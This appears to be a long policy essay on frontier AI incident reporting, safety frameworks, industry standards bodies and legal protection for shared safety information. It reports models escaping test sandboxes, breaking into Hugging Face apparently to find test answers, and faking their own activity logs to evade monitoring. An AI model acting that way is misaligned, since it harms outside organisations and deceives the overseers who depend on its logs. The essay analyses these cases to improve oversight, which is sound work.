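In another way the test is too easy. One published record is enough, so the test can't distinguish a system that handles many cases from one that has handled a single case. A country can reach the highest of the five tiers without covering near misses if its officials have responded to incidents listed in public databases. It must have a formal way to share information, but one agency informing another would count, so a country could reach the top tier without any developer learning anything.

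The same study found that about two thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for spotting AI risks, but only around 40% had such arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Aviation had a similar weakness before the 2025 collision near Washington.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. The news came out in stages:

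- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an intrusion. It didn't know who was behind it.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.
- **July 27:** Hugging Face published a technical timeline.
- **July 30:** Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own tests. Meta also disclosed a similar case.
- **August 3:** Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law to make AI companies disclose such hacks.
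- **Late August:** METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, published an outside investigation.

At the August hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

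That exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. According to Mission Local, the outside investigation found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a lot like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. SB 53 also requires the deception to show a "materially" greater risk of catastrophe. Whether it did is a matter of judgement, and the state may well have been right that it didn't. But its official said so publicly before the investigators had published their findings.

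New York's law was not yet in force. The EU's code, which OpenAI has signed, seems to fit the case better, since it mentions cyberattacks. But one of the models was unreleased, and it isn't clear how the code's reporting duty applies to a model still in testing. A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so state law was more likely to require an announcement from Hugging Face, the victim, than from the company whose models had attacked it.

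### What other developers learned, and what they didn't

The public announcements spread the main lesson to Anthropic and others, and no reporting law played a part. A Google DeepMind employee called the escapes a wake-up call to secure the environments in which companies train models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Other developers learned much less about why OpenAI hadn't stopped its models sooner. The company acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. But it limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that favours stronger regulation, praised the investigators' work but told Mission Local that it "did not really talk at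 all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

A rival may need to hear about those failures more than anything else. Company B can close the gap OpenAI's models used, but it would also want to know who saw the warning signs in May, how they interpreted them and why testing continued. US air accident investigators would have asked all of this, because an airline can't limit their questions.

A law covering near misses might have led to an earlier warning. If OpenAI had been required to report the irregular activity within 15 days, California would have known about it by the end of June, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the activity as reportable, that the state would have understood its importance, and that officials would have warned other developers, which no law requires them to do.

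There may be more such cases. Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which its agents hijacked a German website. KQED points out that other developers may also have had incidents they haven't disclosed.

### What lawmakers have proposed since

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing. The company wants the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI had opposed an earlier, stronger bill and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

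The proposal would clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. The word "could" might also bring in some near misses, which would be an improvement. But the proposal covers only threats to outsiders, so it might exclude the escape at Company A and any incident in which a model damaged only its developer's own systems.

California has mostly acted on other parts of the problem. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. One sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Newsom also told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in response to the summer's incidents (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed giving the government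 enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

Congress has several proposals, which Lau and colleagues describe:

- The Secure AI Development Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on July 21, would set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents and a framework for testing frontier models before release.
- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with sponsors from both parties, would establish federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.
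- The House version of the annual defence bill would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, with protection for whistleblowers. The House passed it by 216 votes to 212.

The first two were newly introduced bills at the start of August. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, expects a national law in the first part of 2027, after the new Congress takes office.

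Warner's system would have added little after July 21, since OpenAI had already made the information public. Its value would depend on whether companies used it to report events that nobody else knew about, such as the activity OpenAI noticed in May. A voluntary system can get such reports, as NASA's does from pilots, but the pilots get something in return for reporting.

### Do broad duties make companies say less?

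The Frontier Model Forum warns that laws requiring incident reports can reduce sharing between companies, which "will rationally limit what they share" if sharing exposes them to reporting requirements.

A law meant to reveal near misses could discourage developers from privately warning each other about them. Suppose it requires a report whenever a developer discovers that a model could have escaped a sandbox. Company A finds that a forgotten server made this possible and privately warns Company B. If B then finds a similar server of its own, it has 15 days to tell the state. B's lawyers may prefer not to receive such warnings, and A's may worry that B's report will mention where the tip came from.

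The Forum also argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the important ones. This has happened with reports from England's hospitals, but they file far more than AI developers would. If each of the Forum's six members reported 50 near misses a year, officials would receive 300, or fewer than one a day, and a competent team could read them all. The Forum's complaint about vague definitions is stronger, because reports can't be compared if companies interpret "near miss" differently.

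Critics of relying on voluntary channels reply that companies leave out whatever embarrasses them, and the events of July give this some support. The Forum's members had agreed 16 months earlier to share information about dangerous autonomous behaviour. Yet Anthropic, a member, began checking its tests only after OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that no private warning had prompted it to look sooner. OpenAI may not have understood what it was seeing in May, so this doesn't prove that it held anything back, but it is hard to call the episode a success for voluntary sharing.

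Anthropic disclosed its three incidents although no law required it to, which is evidence for the other side. It suggests that companies will sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts, at least when a rival has gone first and the public is already paying attention. Disclosure is harder to expect from the first company to have a problem, which has neither encouragement.

The case for requiring reports of serious near misses seems stronger than the case for keeping them voluntary. The Forum objects mainly to what might happen to a company after it reports, and a law can change that.

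### Separating reports from punishment

Aviation separates reporting from enforcement by sending pilots' reports to NASA, which can't punish anyone, while the regulator waives penalties for many honest mistakes. An AI version might require developers to report near misses to a body with no power to fine them. Its staff would remove identifying details and send the lesson to every other developer. The regulator would promise not to use the report as evidence against the company.

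SB 53 contains no such promise. The attorney general enforces the law, as O'Melveny notes, and can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own published safety framework. A frank account of an incident might reveal such a breach, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to disclose as little as possible in the "short and plain statement."

The protection would need limits. Aviation's doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the same rule would probably have excluded the attack on Hugging Face, which harmed another company. But it could have covered the irregular activity in May. That would have given OpenAI some reason to report the warning signs early, while leaving it responsible for what its models did later.

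A waiver may be less likely to persuade an AI company. A pilot who reports a mistake may keep their licence and career, but a $1 million fine hardly matters to a company that spends billions on computing. Developers have more to fear from lawsuits and bad publicity, and a regulator can't waive a lawsuit by Hugging Face. Whether the law should keep shared reports out of court is a separate question.

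Taking reports from individuals might work better, since they have more to lose. SB 53 already protects employees who assess the risk of critical incidents when they raise concerns, and both the public and developers can use its reporting channel, according to Sidley. But a late amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic's incidents arose from a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, so a contractor may be the first to notice the next incident.

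Whoever receives the reports will also need to understand them, as NASA's analysts do. California gave the job to an office better known for responding to earthquakes and wildfires, but the office has started to recruit people from the field, including a researcher who worked on *Trust but Verify*.

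## Do common standards raise developers' safety practice or fix it at a minimum?

Most frontier AI developers now publish similar-looking safety frameworks, so some practices clearly spread. But developers disagree about which risks to include, and at least two have loosened promises to hold back a dangerous model. There is little evidence that common standards have made the weakest developers safer, partly because the people who grade frameworks mostly see only what companies write.

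### How one company's policy became law

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. The company would test new models for dangerous skills, such as giving real help with a biological weapon. If a model reached a set threshold, Anthropic would have to strengthen its security and safeguards before going further. OpenAI published a framework based on the same idea that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised governments they would publish such frameworks.

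In 2025, METR compared 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that most included capability thresholds, protection for model weights and conditions for halting a release. The Frontier Model Forum published technical reports on how to carry out parts of a framework, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. By the end of September 2025, about two years after Anthropic introduced the idea, the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both expected large developers to have a safety framework.

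It was mainly the structure of safety frameworks that spread between developers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI. Auditors certify the management system, so a company can earn the certificate without anybody examining its newest model. The auditors of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, worked in much the same way. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared AI developers' frameworks with international risk management standards and found both similarities and differences.

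Contracts can also spread a practice, since a company that lists its shares on a stock exchange agrees to the exchange's rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange, has proposed AI safety standards to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The standards would require a yearly independent examination and public reports on a company's AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). But a company that dislikes an exchange's rules can usually list elsewhere.

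Developers adopt common technical standards more readily than common safety standards. Mexico Business News' *Major AI Labs Fall Short of Emerging Global Safety Standards* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block gave some of their tools for building AI agents to a shared foundation. One was Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to other software. Companies adopt a protocol like this because their products need to work together, but a developer has no similar commercial reason to adopt a rival's test for deception.

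### Have the frameworks converged?

The frameworks have converged more in outline than in which risks they cover. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own framework. Both companies had read the same research and presumably each other's frameworks.

Some developers have weakened their safety promises. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's new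 policy also separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular risk reports.

The frameworks have become more detailed about testing and reporting, but their most demanding promises now depend more on what rivals do.

SB 53 may add to this problem. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, so publishing "we will pause" is riskier than publishing "we will consider pausing". But OpenAI added its clause about rivals before the law existed, so the law can't explain that change.

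### What independent graders can see

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice for each criterion from the other frameworks would have scored 52%.

The gap between 35% and 52% roughly measures how much even the best company could gain from its rivals' published practices. The other 48% covers material that no company had written into its framework, such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk. A common standard that only collected existing practice would omit all of this material.

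These scores depend on the criteria, and SaferAI, the group behind the study, advocates stricter risk management. More importantly, the scores measure companies' written frameworks rather than their practice, so a company could score higher by writing a better document without changing what it does.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, looks at a wider range of evidence in its *AI Safety Index*, including companies' test results and answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, including Meta, got a D or D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

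The graders can't inspect a company's test environments, and in July 2026 the two companies with the best grades both disclosed that models had escaped from theirs. The grades could still be right, because a worse company might have had more escapes and noticed fewer. But nothing in the index indicated that containment was a particular weakness.

### Sharing methods without setting a minimum

A practice repository can spread good methods without requiring anyone to adopt them. The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance had over 120 members by August 4, 2026, when it proposed its SAFE guidelines (SiliconANGLE, *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026). According to Techzine, the alliance plans to identify recurring "patterns of failure" in the systems that control AI and publish practical recommendations.

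That is a sensible combination. In the first section's example, Company A's sandbox-scanning program reached other companies without the story behind it. A repository like this could supply both the program and the story.

However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't join the alliance at its launch, so it may have to study their failures from the outside. All three back Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to fix flaws in widely used open-source software, so companies seem more willing to work together on flaws in other people's products than on flaws in their own.

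Developers already have many places to share methods. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists at least eight groups that the company helped found or takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum and the newer Appia. Some do narrow technical work, such as showing where an image came from. A smaller developer would struggle to follow them all, and a long list of memberships isn't evidence that a company has changed anything.

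### A self-regulator modelled on Wall Street's

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most powerful models before release. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Hassabis wanted the industry to fund most of it so that it could afford top researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

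The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines firms, sets qualifying exams for their staff, and can fine or expel them. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join. The SEC, a government agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments.

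The Trump administration was considering a body of this kind by July 20, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, states that the administration drafted an executive order but the plan stalled. It says Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The three companies then planned their own organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

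The Authority would have four main jobs:

- support testing by outsiders before a developer releases a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The rules on incident reports could be the most useful for pooling knowledge, because companies can't easily compare reports that use different definitions. But the published accounts leave unclear who would receive the reports and whether anyone would pass the lessons on to other developers.

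The planners also hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the planners doubt it has enough resources.

The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though they hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. As of early December 2026, the Authority doesn't appear to have launched.

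### What the Authority would lack

The planned Standards Authority would take on FINRA's functions without its legal backing. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that no law would make developers join, no government agency would oversee the Authority, and the companies haven't explained how it would enforce its standards. INPO, the nuclear industry's own group, managed without legal power, but a regulator and an insurer supported it.

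Giving a private body real legal power would also raise a constitutional problem, because US courts limit how far the government can hand its authority to private groups. The law professor Kevin Frazier has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that existing government systems aren't suited to detecting the risks of advanced AI or judging developers' safeguards. A purely voluntary Authority would largely avoid the constitutional question, but only because nobody would have to obey it.

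*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA's examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, which he ran through an investment advice business that FINRA had no power to regulate. An AI authority that looked only at models awaiting release could likewise miss what a developer's other unreleased models were doing.

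Meta and many developers of open models, which anybody can download, would probably not be in the first group the Authority evaluates. They could come under its standards later if their models passed a capability threshold set by the Authority. Leaving them out at first is the weakest part of the plan as a way to raise minimum standards, because a minimum helps most when it applies to the companies below it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the three best grades in the *AI Safety Index*, while Meta was among the companies with a D or worse.

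Extending common standards to more companies raises a different objection, about who writes them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but accused the leading US companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, even though Cohere competes with these companies. If a standard requires a test that costs $5 million, Google can easily afford it, but a small developer might have to give up.

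Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a simpler doubt, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation.

The companies have since asked for more than self-regulation. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on AI on the same day at the start of December.

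### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the government's plan for a regulator, but they signed the Accord, which committed them to much less.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls:

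1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

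The last layer addresses a real weakness in how companies handle safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A committee that heard such warnings directly might have asked why nobody had acted on them.

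But a company could have all four layers and learn little from them. Company A monitored its agent's commands but overlooked the network traffic. If the internal team, the auditor and the board committee each asked only whether the command monitor worked, they would all get a reassuring answer.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could help them learn from each other. Under the four layers, findings go to the company's own board, and developers don't have to tell rivals about failures.

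The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it puts no public authority in charge of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

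### From a promise to a prosecutor's question

The Accord gained some indirect legal weight about nine weeks later, on December 3, when Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors guidance on judging companies' compliance programmes for AI. A compliance programme is the rules, training and checks a company uses to avoid breaking the law. Prosecutors consider its quality when deciding whether to charge the company with a crime.

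*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Blanche's memo calls the Accord "informative". It creates no new legal obligations and doesn't require any particular test, record-keeping method or compliance structure, so a company without an independent board committee has broken no rule. But if prosecutors investigate a signer without one, its lawyers will have to explain why it lacked something its chief executive had publicly endorsed.

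The guidance covers companies that develop, deploy or merely use AI, so it reaches far more companies than the six signers. The Department of Justice (2026) didn't mention the Accord in its press release, and prosecutors may give the Accord little weight. Compliance officers may take it more seriously. The next day, the trade publication Compliance Week ran *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance programs* (2026). A cautious company might copy the four layers simply because they are the clearest list available, and the layers could become a fixed minimum this way without legislation.

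The memo gives companies some reasons to do more than copy a list. Under the memo, prosecutors should ask whether a programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. They should also consider what a company allowed its AI to do and whether its controls were a reasonable response to the risk. Telling an AI system to "follow the law" isn't enough by itself.

Prosecutors can also give credit to a programme that failed to prevent misconduct. Smalley (2026) writes in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that finding a problem early enough to fix it and reporting it to the authorities can count strongly in a company's favour. That should make managers less afraid of looking for problems.

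Another test is whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and its AI did. Company A would have had some trouble meeting it because its monitoring didn't cover network traffic. Few standards help both prosecutors and a company's own engineers, but better records would, since engineers need the same records to work out how an agent escaped.

However, the guidance matters only when prosecutors suspect a crime. According to the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't by itself make a company criminally liable. Most near misses will never come to a prosecutor's attention.

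### Would a common minimum help?

The best argument for a common minimum is that OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their own safety promises, having concluded that how much they could do depended partly on their rivals. Without a minimum, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone. If every developer had to meet the same requirement, a careful one would lose less by meeting it.

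Common standards also make it easier to compare the safety of different developers' models. If one developer reports that its model helped with 12% of dangerous requests and another reports a "moderate" risk, customers and officials can't tell which model is safer. They could if both developers had to run the same test. But a shared test gives developers a target to train for, so an outside body would need to keep some of the questions secret and replace them often.

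One argument against detailed common standards is that nobody yet knows how to do much of this work well. The early frameworks concentrated on what people might do with a released or stolen model, but the trouble in July 2026 came from the companies' own safety tests. A detailed standard written in 2024 would probably have left out that danger, and a committee might have needed two more years to add it.

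A company could also meet some of these minimum standards with paperwork alone, because it is easier to check that a framework exists than that its thresholds are sensible. A minimum is likely to do more good if it includes the weaker developers, requires actions that somebody can check, and has an expiry date so that it has to be reconsidered. The planned Authority doesn't yet include the weaker developers, and the Accord covers more companies but has no one to check them.

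### Steps to follow or a case to make

Standards can be prescriptive or goal-based. A prescriptive rule, such as "search every test environment for outside connections before each run", sets out steps to follow. A goal-based rule, such as "show why a model under test cannot reach outside systems", sets an aim and requires the developer to argue that it has met it.

After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain's offshore oil industry moved away from relying mostly on detailed regulations. The official inquiry recommended that each operator write a safety case for its platform, and Parliament made this compulsory. The idea was that engineers who had to explain how their own platform might catch fire would find dangers that a general rulebook had missed.

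| | Prescriptive rule | Goal-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| What an inspector checks | Whether the company did the step | Whether the argument and evidence are convincing |
| Skill the inspector needs | Moderate | High, close to the developer's own |
| Effect on a weak developer | Gives clear instructions | May produce a copied or shallow argument |
| When the technology changes | Can become useless until someone rewrites it | The company has to revise its argument |
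| Typical box-ticking | Doing the step carelessly | Assuming safety and then writing the case for it |

The escapes of July 2026 show why developers probably need both specific required checks and goal-based rules. A required search for open connections would probably have found the one that Anthropic's models used, and an inspector could have repeated the search in an afternoon. The same search might have missed the unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's models out. A goal-based rule would have made OpenAI explain what would stop a model that discovered a new flaw. If OpenAI had no such safeguard, someone might have noticed before the test began.

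The goal-based rule works only if the person who reads the argument is able and willing to reject it. An independent adviser approved the Nimrod aircraft's safety case without proper checks. In AI, most people with enough expertise work for the developers, and the government's testing centre may already be short of resources.

Prescriptive rules therefore suit simple precautions that a developer has no good excuse for skipping, such as keeping complete logs and checking a sandbox for open connections. A reasoned argument is better for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to test, use internally or release, since a fixed list of steps would soon be out of date. The EU's code of practice already moves in this direction by asking developers to explain why a model's risks are acceptable. To answer seriously, a developer would have to disclose the test results and weaknesses it most wants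 to keep from its rivals.

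## How confidential does shared safety information have to be?

A developer's name and the working details of an attack usually need protection, but the cause of a failure can often be made public. Confidentiality alone won't make rivals share, though, because a warning takes work to write and mostly benefits competitors.

### Why would a rival share at all?

Suppose six developers each learn one lesson a month. A developer loses 5 units of value by sharing its lesson, through engineers' time, legal advice and the risk of embarrassment. Each of the other five developers gains 2 units from the lesson. If everybody shares, each developer loses 5 units a month and receives 10, for a net gain of 5.

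| Company A's monthly gain | The other five share | The other five keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Company A shares | 5 | −5 |
| Company A keeps quiet | 10 | 0 |

Company A is better off by 5 if it doesn't share, whatever the others do. If all six companies reason this way, nobody shares and they all gain nothing.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, reach the same result in a model that leaves out embarrassment and lawsuits. Two firms each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. If firm A shares more, firm B can rely on A's work and spend less, which leaves B with less to offer in return. A is therefore worse off for having shared. When both firms are free to choose, the only stable outcome is no sharing, although compulsory sharing would lower both firms' total costs.

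*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) is more optimistic. In its model, a firm that shares more encourages its competitor to share more too, and sharing is most valuable in highly competitive industries. The model assumes that sharing makes customers trust the industry's products and buy more of them. That is plausible for security software, but customers of AI developers may never hear about a private warning, in which case it can't lead them to buy more.

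### Changing the sums

Reciprocity helps if the six developers expect to keep exchanging lessons. The others can stop sharing with Company A once they catch it withholding a lesson, so it saves 5 once and loses 5 in every later month. Company A is then better off sharing as long as the exchange is likely to last more than another month.

But the others may not notice when Company A withholds a lesson, especially one from a near miss, which is easy to hide. If they discover only one withheld lesson in ten, Company A's expected loss each time is a tenth of its future gains, so sharing is in its interest only if it expects more than ten further months of exchange.

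Excluding a member also hurts those who remain. With five members, each gives up 5 and receives 8, so its net gain falls from 5 to 3. With four members the net gain is 1, and with three each member loses 1. This club could therefore expel two members but not three, so the threat of expulsion is less convincing than it would be in a club of hundreds. The expelled developer would also go on building models without the others' lessons.

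An insurer could make sharing pay for a developer even if no other developer shared. Suppose one insurer covers all six developers, and each lesson cuts future claims by 2 at each of the five that receive it. The insurer can take 6 off the premium of the developer that shared the lesson and still save 4 overall. If it covers only two of the recipients, it saves 4 in claims, which is less than the discount. Liu, Zafar and Au (2014) proposed in *Rethinking FS-ISAC* that insurance be added to membership of the banks' information-sharing centre, and found in a simulation that this could align members' interests.

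Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses the others suffer, minus a fixed rebate. Company A would then care about Company B's losses as much as its own. The organiser would have to measure those losses and calculate what they would be if everyone behaved ideally. Doing both is hard for stolen data and probably impossible for rare catastrophes. Any payment for lessons would also encourage members to submit trivial ones, so somebody would have to judge their quality.

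### What a company risks by sharing

The cost of 5 in the example combines several risks, and each needs a different kind of protection.

| Risk | What creates it | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Evidence of who knew what, and when | Legal privilege |
| Penalties from regulators | Evidence of a broken rule | A recipient that can't punish, or a waiver |
| Bad publicity | The company's name | Removing names |
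| Loss of trade secrets | Training methods and unreleased abilities | Leaving out details, or delay |
| Help to attackers | Working prompts and unfixed flaws | Limited access until there is a fix |

Publicity seems to affect what researchers can publish. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former employees, quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who found it "much harder" to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, met resistance to research that drew attention to extreme risks. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most of its work on such risks, though he thought he might be better than most at ignoring pressure.

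The essay uses the term "safety hoarding" for keeping safety research secret for commercial gain. A developer might do this to be known as the only safe one, or because a remedy would be expensive to adopt and critics would ask why the company hadn't adopted it. This already seems to happen with self-driving cars. The essay describes a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people in the industry treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage, and one called crash data "the new gold".

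The evidence for AI is thinner. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish around 2022. But such restrictions cover all sorts of research, not just safety work, and the essay on safety hoarding itself concludes that harmless reasons such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety work.

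Of the risks on the list, only help to attackers falls mainly on the public. An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* distinguishes a dangerous idea from the details needed to carry it out. A developer could share the idea that its model can help with a difficult step in growing a virus, and rivals could design a test from that without seeing the model's instructions. Harmless information can also become dangerous as technology improves, which is a reason to be more careful with a public archive than with a private message.

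### What hospitals can keep out of court

Hospitals fear lawsuits too, and Congress gave them some protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, a body listed by the federal government that studies errors and recommends improvements. The analysis is then privileged, so someone who sues the hospital can't force it to hand the analysis over. The privilege doesn't cover patients' medical records or information the hospital keeps separately, and the hospital must still make any reports that other laws require.

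In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the Supreme Court of Kentucky showed that a court can keep a hospital's safety analysis confidential while releasing its incident report. A patient broke a hip in a hospital fall, couldn't remember it because of illness, and sued. The hospital had an 8-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page analysis of its causes. The court gave the patient the report because state rules required the hospital to track incidents. It protected the entire analysis, including the facts in it, but noted that the patient could still get those facts in other ways, such as by questioning staff.

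A similar split might work for AI. Suppose Company A's escaped agent damaged another company's data. The victim could get the network logs and question the engineers, while other developers received Company A's analysis of why its monitoring had missed the agent's traffic. The victim wouldn't get that analysis, even though it might be the best evidence that Company A had been careless.

A company can also benefit from privilege in ways that have little to do with learning. In the Eleventh Circuit's *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a doctor who had lost a job after making surgical errors sued for discrimination and wanted the files on colleagues who had made errors but hadn't been fired. The trial judge ordered the employer to produce the files, partly because it used them for other purposes as well as safety reporting. The appeals court ruled that the Act allows such additional uses,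 and the trial judge later decided that the files were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024). But the appeals court warned that an employer might lose the privilege if it used such files in its own defence.

Courts disagree about how far the protection goes:

- In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court refused to protect hospitals' reports of harmful incidents, because the state constitution gives patients a right to see them.
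- An Illinois appeals court rejected Florida's reasoning and held that the federal Act overrides weaker state protections, as Henry, in *Hospital incident reports at risk of discovery in Illinois*, reports.
- In 2026, a New York appeals court denied the privilege because a hospital hadn't shown that its reports reached a patient safety organisation. Audibert (2026), in *The New York Appellate Division’s First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection*, points out that the part of the Act the hospital relied on doesn't require this.
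- A Pennsylvania court refused to protect an incident report and an analysis of causes, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. In 2025, the same court upheld the privilege for another hospital's documents (National Law Review).

Whether safety information stays confidential can depend as much on procedure as on content. Two care facilities lost their privilege under New Jersey's separate state law because their safety committees weren't independent of other committees, according to Mondaq's *NJ High Court Curtails Patient Safety Act Privilege for Injury Reports*.

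The lawyers Faben, Melamed and Nankerville (2024) argue in *An Uncertain Privilege Is No Privilege At All* that courts have misunderstood the Act. If Company A's lawyers can't predict whether a court will protect an analysis, they will probably tell the engineers to write less. A privilege for AI developers would therefore need to specify the recipient, the protected documents and what happens when another law requires a report on the same event.

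California exempts AI incident reports from public-records laws, but that exemption alone doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy. Florida's law on hospitals' internal reviews of doctors protects against both public-records requests and court-ordered disclosure, in separate clauses.

### Hiding one company among six

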